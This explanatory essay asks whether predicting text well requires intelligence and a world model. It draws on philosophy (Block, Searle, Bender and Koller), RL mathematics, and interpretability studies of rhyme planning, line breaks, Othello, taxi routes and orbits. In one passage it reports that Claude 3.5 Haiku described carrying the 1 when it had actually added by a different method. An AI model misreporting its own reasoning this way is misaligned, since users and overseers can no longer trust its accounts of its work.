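Training on text is passive, since the next word is already on the page. A perfect predictor of text would therefore have no reward to pursue and no rule for choosing actions, but it would have to predict people who do pursue goals. To continue the record of a game between two chess grandmasters, it would need to find the sort of moves that grandmasters find. It would predict a beginner's blunders just as well. Such a system could work out what a good planner would do, but somebody else would have to supply the aim, for example by asking for the grandmaster's move instead of the beginner's.

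### The look-up table

Block's conversation machine directly challenges the fourth premise of Sutskever's argument. The programmers imagine every possible conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations that start with all three sentences, and so on. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Block's verdict that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence in the replies is that of the programmers.

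A similar table for predicting text would list every possible passage up to a certain length, with the correct probabilities for the next token beside each. It would predict perfectly and, if Block is right, without any thought.

Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out nonsense would still leave 10¹⁰⁰ sequences if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, and a language model's input can be thousands of times longer than 100 tokens.

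McDermott describes a reply along these lines by the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They say the table is too big to exist, so it would matter only if Alan Turing had meant his conversation test to define thinking, since a definition has to hold in every possible world. Turing needed to claim only that anything that passes the test in the actual world thinks. One can defend Sutskever in the same way, by taking him to claim only that no predictor small enough to exist could predict text well enough without intelligence. A real predictor will constantly receive passages that nobody has written before, so it has to calculate its answers from something much smaller than the table. Block's example leaves open whether that calculation has to be intelligent.

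McDermott goes further and denies that the table is obviously unintelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. A programmer could speed it up by computing its replies in advance and storing them, a common optimisation. Doing this for every possible conversation would produce Block's table without any person thinking up a reply. McDermott argues that if we grant mental states to the original program, we should grant them to the optimised version too. One could answer that the thinking took place when the program computed the replies, and that the table only records it. On either view, something had to do the thinking before the table could exist.

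### The Chinese Room

In the Chinese Room argument, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, which he doesn't know, and the rules tell him which symbols to send back. His replies convince them that they are writing to a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer has nothing he lacks, since it too only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so running a program can never be enough for understanding. An argument about size doesn't answer Searle because his rule book, unlike Block's table, can be as compact and sophisticated as you like.

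The best reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole, including the rules and his notes, may understand Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. But if the system in the room could understand something that Searle did not, it isn't clear why moving it into his memory should change that. He could report only on his own understanding, not the system's.

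The story also makes the work sound much easier than it is. A network with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation per second, Searle would take over 6,000 years to write each token. Our intuitions about a man looking things up in a book may not be reliable for a process that large.

Lin's (2024) *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* applies Searle's conclusion to language models, calling them "modern artifacts in the Chinese Room". Lin accepts that they do more than search stored text, which is all Block's machine does, but thinks they still don't really grasp what words mean. Even if this is right, it limits what Sutskever can claim about understanding more than what he can claim about ability, because the room answers its questions correctly and, under Legg and Hutter's definition,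 intelligence depends only on what a system achieves.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller gave a different kind of argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

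The octopus manages small talk, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can get away with vague praise. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which involves things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

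Searle's room gives perfect replies, but the octopus fails because it cannot predict what B would have said about the bear. The octopus story therefore fits Sutskever's conditional rather well, since predicting B well enough would have required some knowledge of bears and sticks. Bender and Koller deny that anyone could get this knowledge from text.

The most persuasive reply is that the octopus heard only two people chatting, while a language model's training text includes hunting manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. Sutskever told Huang that information about the world leaks into text slowly, but that there is an enormous amount of text. He gave the example that networks trained only on text can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, without any visual input. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and needs sight to learn this much about colour,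 but a network can be trained on trillions of words.

Bender and Koller could respond that one can learn how all the colour words relate to each other and still not know which colour is red. Lin has some evidence for a position in between. People blind from birth can work out a lot about what animals look like, but their knowledge doesn't match that of sighted people perfectly, especially for colour. It seems that one can learn a good deal about the world from words, but not everything. This gap matters less for the many models that developers now also train on images, but a system can't learn from a picture of a bear what a sharpened stick will do to one.

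### People against small models

If predicting text took intelligence, one might expect people to be good at it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people do it, using an online game. Sixty people, including staff of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, read random passages of web text one token at a time, guessing each next token before the website showed it to them. They made 18,530 guesses in all.

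The players guessed the next token correctly 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million weights, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

Part of the gap may come from the strange ways text is split into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

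Models learn to give a probability to every possible next token, not just to guess the likeliest one, so players in a second game estimated probabilities. Because nobody can do this for each of 50,000 tokens, 54 players saw the real next token beside one that a small model had generated, and chose one of eleven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, for how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues used the answers to estimate the players' perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means being as uncertain, on average, as if eight tokens were equally likely. The players did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. The estimate is rough, because some players found the scoring confusing and people are generally bad at giving accurate probabilities.

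GPT-2 small was much worse than its human opponents at writing a coherent page, let alone at reasoning. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones. A predictor also benefits from knowing many rare names and formatting habits that have little to do with whether a text makes sense.

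People can be intelligent and still predict tokens badly, so a small model can predict better than they do without being nearly as intelligent. "Well enough" in Sutskever's argument therefore can't just mean "better than people do". A model can fail to identify the murderer and still predict better overall than a human reader, because it is slightly better at predicting thousands of commas and surnames.

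### Perfect and trained predictors

A perfect predictor would know the true probability of every token in every context, including contexts that nobody has written yet. Even someone who agreed with Searle about understanding would find it hard to deny that such a predictor had most of the abilities people call intelligence. Training stops after adjusting a limited number of weights to lower the average loss on a limited amount of text, so it does not produce a perfect predictor.

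We also can't tell from a model's loss how far it is from perfect prediction. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because writers could often have chosen another word, such as "broke" instead of "shattered". We don't know how large this unavoidable loss is for ordinary text. A very good model's remaining loss might come almost entirely from this uncertainty, or it might include many failures to work out something the text implies, such as who committed the murder in a detective story.

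A low loss on text that resembles the training text is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in situations that do not resemble it. Sutskever made this point himself in a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his 2023 claim, which was about a network that predicts well enough, not about the networks anyone had trained.

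## Is a deployed language model still only predicting?

The chatbots and agents people use have gone through post-training as well as next-token prediction, so what is true of a pure predictor may not be true of them. One argument over this began in June 2025, when the critic Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He described them as systems that guess likely words and "mimic and mirror" people instead of thinking.

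Kelsey Piper quoted these lines in The Argument in 2026 and replied that they describe a base model, not ChatGPT. She calls such descriptions "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely literally false but still mislead people. She compares Claude, a current assistant, with GPT-2, the old base model that invented a president when she asked about 1880. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter" to the question, GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a story about a Mrs. Taylor who had buried the old question among some old documents. Claude wrote a poem that named Rutherford B. Hayes. The metre was poor, but the poem was clearly an attempt to follow the instruction.

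GPT-2 is tiny as well as untrained in following instructions, which makes the contrast less decisive. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short statement about how its assistants work, explains that even a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if a developer lays out the text as a dialogue between a User and an Assistant. The model then continues the dialogue with what the Assistant would say. Post-training makes the answers more helpful, but a good enough predictor can answer questions without it.

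Piper also asks why a language model can write something deliberately unlikely on request if it can only produce the likeliest text. But surprising text usually follows a request for it, so a good predictor would produce it too.

Piper had written that almost all of language models' intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after the base model is trained. The reader who told Piper that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions also argued that almost all the information in a language model comes from the base model. They could both be right, since a model might learn chemistry in its initial training and learn to answer chemistry questions during fine-tuning. The output format stays the same throughout, but that alone can't support Harper's conclusion.

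### Evolution and arithmetic

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agreed with Piper but wanted a better answer to her commenters. He argues that they confuse the process that shaped the network with what the network does when it solves a problem. "Next-token predictor" describes the process, and the problem-solving may be quite unlike it. Evolution optimised people for survival and reproduction, but people don't think about either when they work out a sum. They don't even think that the right answer will lead to good grades, then a good job and eventually children.

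Alexander compares people and language models at several levels. Evolution corresponds to the companies that design language models. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so people evolved ways of learning, and the most powerful of these, if predictive processing is right, is predicting the next sensation. The companies trained their networks to predict the next token. In both cases, prediction built up knowledge, such as the fact that tigers pounce. Alexander concludes that people are predictors at the same level as language models are, and that a language model may also be doing mathematics at the level where people do it.

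Alexander admits that the simple version of the analogy is "slightly off". Reproduction is the goal of the outermost process, so it corresponds to a company's profit rather than to next-token prediction, which corresponds to the prediction of sensations. This correction makes the analogy closer but less secure, because it relies on predictive processing, a much more disputed theory than evolution.

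Another difference is that a person can do arithmetic without producing offspring, but whatever a language model calculates has to end in scores for the next token. This may matter less than it seems, since someone taking a spoken exam also has to turn every thought into a next word.

The analogy removes one argument against intelligence in language models, but it doesn't show that they are intelligent. Evolution produced sponges as well as mathematicians, so optimising something for reproduction doesn't guarantee that it will think, and neither does optimising a network for prediction. A reader made the same point about the analogy's scope in a reply to another comment under the Astral Codex Ten article.

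Alexander expects the processes inside a model to look like "good, normal thinking", with steps such as carrying the one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined that it ended in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had carried the 1. That is the method taught in schools, not the one the model used, but the model did calculate the sum rather than guess which number tends to follow "59".

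### What the system is for

Grzankowski and colleagues ask why people who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor stop at that description. At a lower level, the model only does arithmetic on arrays of numbers, yet nobody calls it just a number cruncher. They think this is because developers adjusted the numbers to make the model good at predicting tokens, which gave it the function of predicting them. Later training can give it a further function.

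Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people now use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. They conclude that WD-40 is still just a water displacer, because a new use doesn't change a thing's function unless somebody also redesigns it for that use. Language models are like Play-Doh, because developers do redesign them, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to answer questions and give advice.

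This is a good reply to the word "just", but it doesn't address Harper's claim about thinking. We judge a thing by how well it performs its function. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice has failed at its job, even if the advice was a likely continuation of the text, but that failure doesn't settle whether the chatbot thought about the advice.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction alone can't explain why models differ in what they can do. Imagine one language model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The first can answer a question about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not one about how to whisk an egg, though both models predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues compare people who say models "just" predict the next token to biologists who took a gene's-eye view, which holds that selection acts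 only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves, which can damage the genome they belong to. A biologist who looks only at competition between genes will miss this conflict between gene and genome.

A critic could answer that the training data explains the difference between the baseball model and the baking model. It does, but that means we need to know what a model has learned as well as how it produces text. Their own description of what it has learned is modest, and Harper could probably accept it. They call language models "next token predictors and token network mapping devices", meaning that the models learn a network of associations among tokens.

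### Matching text and earning reward

The change of function also appears in the mathematics of training. Next-token prediction looks for the weights that minimise

L = E[−ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …],

while reinforcement learning looks for the weights that maximise

J = E[r(q, y)].

- x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the tokens of a text from the training data, and p is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it.
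- r(q, y) is the reward for the model's complete response y to a prompt q.
- E is an average. In L it runs over texts from the training data. In J it runs over the model's own responses.

Suppose 60 per cent of the people who answer a question in the training data get it right, and the other 40 per cent repeat a common mistake. As with "shattered" and "broke", the best predictor matches these frequencies and has an average loss of 0.67. If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, this model's expected reward is 0.6. Reinforcement learning would push the probability of the right answer towards 1. When that probability reaches 0.99, the expected reward is also 0.99, but the average loss on the original text has risen to 1.85, because the model now predicts the common mistake far less often than people make it.

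Reinforcement learning scores the whole response, so it can favour a token for what it leads to. Suppose people start 70 per cent of their answers to a puzzle with a quick guess and 30 per cent by checking the facts, and are right 30 per cent of the time after a guess and 90 per cent after a check. A perfect predictor would copy these habits and be right 48 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning favours the rarer opening, because a model that always starts by checking is right 90 per cent of the time.

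Piper's commenter still has a point, because the two kinds of training are closely related. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each adjustment changes the probabilities of the tokens in a text, just as in next-token prediction. But the model wrote the text, and the reward determines the size and direction of the change. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model started with. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by a strength β, the best possible distribution is

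p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where p₀ is the starting distribution and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is literally the old distribution with the high-reward responses scaled up. In the 60/40 example, the right answer ends up with a probability of 0.80 if β is 1, and above 0.99 if β is 0.2. "Shifting the distribution" is therefore an accurate description, but it covers both a slight nudge and a nearly complete change of behaviour.

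The word "prediction" fits less well after such training, because there is no existing text to check the model against. The software draws the output from the model's own probabilities, so if we say the model predicts its own output, that prediction could hardly fail.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the network is like an actor or author with a huge repertoire. It still predicts, in the sense that it works out what the Assistant would say next, and Anthropic holds that this basic picture remains true after post-training. If so, Piper is wrong that a deployed model has stopped being a predictor. But Harper's argument would still fail, because an author needs to get the physics from somewhere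 to write a physicist's lines.

### Planning a rhyme

Neither objective specifies how the network should produce its output, so researchers have to look inside. A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others. This tracing only describes the substitute, so they checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in Haiku itself.

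In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme.

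When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the next line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended in "green". They tried this kind of intervention at each token of the prompt, and only the one at the line break had any effect. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons, so Haiku was preparing for the rhyme as it wrote. In a sample of 25 other poems, Haiku ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

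This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it. How often it does so is unclear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either their tools missed the features or Haiku had not planned a word. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from these successes.

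Several groups have since looked for planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn against calling every trace of a future word a plan. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, researchers may be able to read the coming numbers from its internal state, but counting takes no planning. They call it planning only if an internal representation causes the model both to write the later word and to write something suitable before it.

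The researchers tested this on the Qwen-3 family with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-weight model usually chose "an", but did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the planned word. In couplets, they could change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line. But the rest of the second line didn't seem to lead up to the new rhyme, so they found little planning of the kind seen in Haiku.

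Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more positive in *What's the plan?*. They studied 23 open models. To change the rhyme, they took the average difference in a model's activity between, say, lines ending in "-ick" and lines ending in "-ain", and added it to the model's activity. After a first line about a house of reddish brick, one model had written that the house stood for years "enduring every trick". After the change, it favoured "enduring sun and rain". In another test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line had led up to it.

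However, most of these changes worked only at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme, so they may have altered the task instead of a plan. The line break is a better place to look for a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced the internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including one with 70 billion weights. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, even though information about the rhyme was also present at the line break.

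*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the line break in four much smaller models. When Jacopin injected a rhyming word there, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin had to use a different method from Anthropic's to find features. The paper presents the result as limiting the Haiku finding rather than refuting it.

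So some language models plan rhymes, and others rhyme without planning. Planning can help a model even if all it does is predict the next token. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of Anthropic's researchers gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what you call a person who studies the stars. To predict "An", the model has to work out that the next word will start with a vowel.

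When a model is trained on next-token prediction, it may wrongly favour "a", but the training text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models that must continue from their own bad choices, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, may face more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found better planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but they also found planning in the base versions. Planning therefore begins before post-training, though post-training may strengthen it.

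### Counting characters

Predicting line breaks is a next-token prediction task, and it provides the clearest evidence against a simple contrast between predicting and calculating. Lines in old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum width. To predict where such a line will break, a model must track how much room is left, using only token numbers and no image of the page.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In one example, the limit is 50 characters per line, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

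The researchers found that Haiku keeps a running count of characters by adding up the lengths of the tokens. It represents this count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions, and the line width on a similar curve. Attention heads in the network rotate one curve against the other to estimate how many characters remain on the line. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the likely next word, and predicts a line break if the word is too long.

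To check that Haiku uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues erased the six-dimensional representation. Haiku became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its other predictions hardly changed. Replacing the count of 42 with other values also changed whether Haiku broke the line. The count isn't exact, and readings from an early layer were typically off by about five characters. The result concerns a single model and a task that Gurnee and colleagues consider especially natural for language models, so other abilities may have messier explanations.

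Alexander uses this study to argue that the label "next-token predictor" describes very little of what happens inside a model. The study supports that point well, since Haiku predicted a token by measuring, subtracting and comparing. It gives less support to Piper's emphasis on post-training, because even tiny models can learn from ordinary text where to break lines. Someone who doubts that language models think could reply that a word processor also calculates where to break a line.

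### Shanahan's caution

That reply is close to the view of Murray Shanahan, who takes the abilities of language models seriously but distrusts the words people use for them. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that the better these systems mimic human language, the more easily we see them as more human-like than they are. Words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse because they carry philosophical assumptions. Shanahan recommends repeatedly stepping back to remember how language models, and the larger systems that contain them, work. *LLMorphism* (2026) repeats his warning that a conversation with a language model can create the illusion of a thinking creature, although the model lacks the kind of grounding in the world that humans have.

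Shanahan doesn't share Harper's low opinion of prediction. In a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, he finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". So he can accept every result about rhymes and line breaks and still ask whether "planning" is the right word. A person who plans a poem usually wants to write one, and can abandon the plan or explain it. The experiments show only that a representation of a later word influences the words before it.

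Hanna and Ameisen address this concern by stating exactly what "planning" means and how to test for it. Another approach is to treat the model as playing a role. In his follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan notes that this makes mental words fairly safe to use. We can then say that the Assistant believes something, much as we say that Hamlet does, without deciding whether the network believes anything. Marks and colleagues go further and recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, because they think this helps predict its behavior.

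Harper's word "guess" needs the same care. We usually say people guess when they can't work something out, but when Haiku breaks a line in the right place, it has calculated roughly how much room is left.

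## Does accurate prediction show that a model represents the world?

When Haiku counts characters to predict a line break, it represents a fact about the text. Researchers also want to know whether training on text can give a network a world model, an internal representation that lets it work out how a situation will develop. Accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a network has one, because the network might predict well from patterns that have little to do with the situation. Nobody can list all the facts behind ordinary text, so most experiments use tiny worlds that researchers know completely, such as a board game, a street map or planets orbiting a star.

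### A board inside the network

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a token naming a square, such as E3, and the network learned to predict the next token. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves,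 removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Here, the fact was whether a square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for probes of the same kind trained on the activations of an untrained network.

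A probe may be able to read the board even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe read one disc as having changed colour, then let the network continue. If the network used the board, its predictions should now be legal on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

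*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which something keeps calling out legal moves for your game, and you then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The intervention corresponds to swapping a seed and hearing different moves.

Li and colleagues' probes were small neural networks, so the probes might have computed the board state when the Othello network had not. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this doubt, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) had already largely removed it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used linear probes, which can do little more than add up weighted activations. These probes were only about 75 per cent accurate at telling black from white, but accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent when the researchers labelled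 each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did represent the board, in terms of "mine" and "yours".

The board isn't the whole explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use shortcuts then, since few squares are still empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's error rate was below 0.1 per cent for one move, but between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent for two moves in a row.

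### A taxi network and its street map

Without the probes and interventions, the legal moves would have been weak evidence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

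Their main experiment used Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained each of three networks on a different kind. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from "noisy" shortest routes, for which they varied the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third learned from random walks through the streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as north or south-east, but no map.

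The networks gave valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new journeys. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the networks for consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, it has the same options from there. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that were likely under a network after one route, and checked whether they were also likely after the other. If even one was not, the network failed that case. The shortest-path network passed in 10 per cent of cases, the noisy one in 5 per cent and the random-walk one in 50 per cent.

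The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. A program went through thousands of generated routes, using real streets wherever it could and adding an imaginary one only when a route required it. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

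### Two models that agree until a detour

A small example shows how near-perfect predictions can hide such a problem. Suppose a town has a complete grid of streets, and every taxi drives all its blocks east first and then all its blocks north. Two models have learned to predict these trips:

- The counting model counts moves. If the destination is two blocks east and two north, it outputs east twice, north twice and then "stop".
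- The position model keeps track of where the taxi is. It outputs east until the taxi has gone far enough east, then north until it arrives.

The two models make identical predictions on every trip in the training data, so they have the same loss, and we could never tell them apart using more data of this kind. Now suppose roadworks force the taxi to go north on its first move.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Where the taxi stops |
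|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trip, either model | east | east | north | north | 2 east, 2 north |
| Detour, counting model | north (forced) | east | north | north | 1 east, 3 north |
| Detour, position model | north (forced) | east | east | north | 2 east, 2 north |

The models still agree on the second move and differ from the third onward. Even then, the counting model always turns onto a real street, so a test that checked only for legal turns would miss the problem until the taxi stopped in the wrong place.

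Vafa and colleagues ran a test like this on their networks. They replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. With no turns replaced, the shortest-path network produced valid routes for 99 per cent of journeys. Its success rate fell to 69 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of turns, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. When they replaced half, it failed every time, while the random-walk network still succeeded on 97 per cent of journeys.

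The random walks wandered so much that a shortcut like counting moves would have raised the loss. The random-walk network also had about thirty times as many training routes as the shortest-path network, but that is probably not the main reason it succeeded, because the noisy network had ten times as many as the shortest-path network and was no more consistent.

Othello shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on championship games, where players choose moves to win. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of its moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games, which had also seen far more games. Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality is therefore most plausible where the training data is varied enough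 that every shortcut would raise the loss.

### A good map and a lost taxi

The random-walk network contained a much better map than its routes suggested. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a distinct pattern of activations for nearly every intersection. To test whether the network used these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then made the move that led from that intersection to the destination. When they inserted the patterns of random intersections instead, it made that move in only 8 per cent. A probe could also predict which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89 per cent accuracy.

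Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the network losing track of its position. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. If the destination is still far away after many moves, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for a different one can take over. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. Situations in which the destination was still far away after many moves made up 0.1 per cent of those in training but 5.4 per cent of those in the journeys used for drawing the map.

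They partly repaired the network by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on the hardest detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The second improvement is modest, so a weak position signal probably isn't the only problem. Vafa and colleagues had also drawn maps from journeys like those in the training data, and those maps looked similarly wrong.

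The consistency test is more clearly open to reinterpretation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. They could read the correct position from the network's activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The network had represented the two routes as ending in the same place, but it made errors on the difficult continuations.

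The shortest-path networks, by contrast, did have poor maps. When Beckmann and colleagues probed them for the intersection that a turn would lead to, accuracy was 24 per cent for the network trained on exact shortest paths and 12 per cent for the one trained on noisy ones. A wrong turn can therefore come from a bad map or from losing track of position on a good one, and we can't tell which from the turn alone.

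An extra training objective can also improve a network's map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used deeper networks and trained them to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks, the probe for the next intersection was 95 per cent accurate with this objective and 82 per cent accurate without it.

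### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions highly predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the Sun, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn this force law.

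Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' coordinates. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet instead. They reasoned that a network that already represented masses and distances should learn this from a few examples. But after training on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

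In a larger test, the researchers gave the network forces from 9,000 systems, plus two from each system in the test. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. The two known forces make up for this, because only the distance changes along the orbit. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance.

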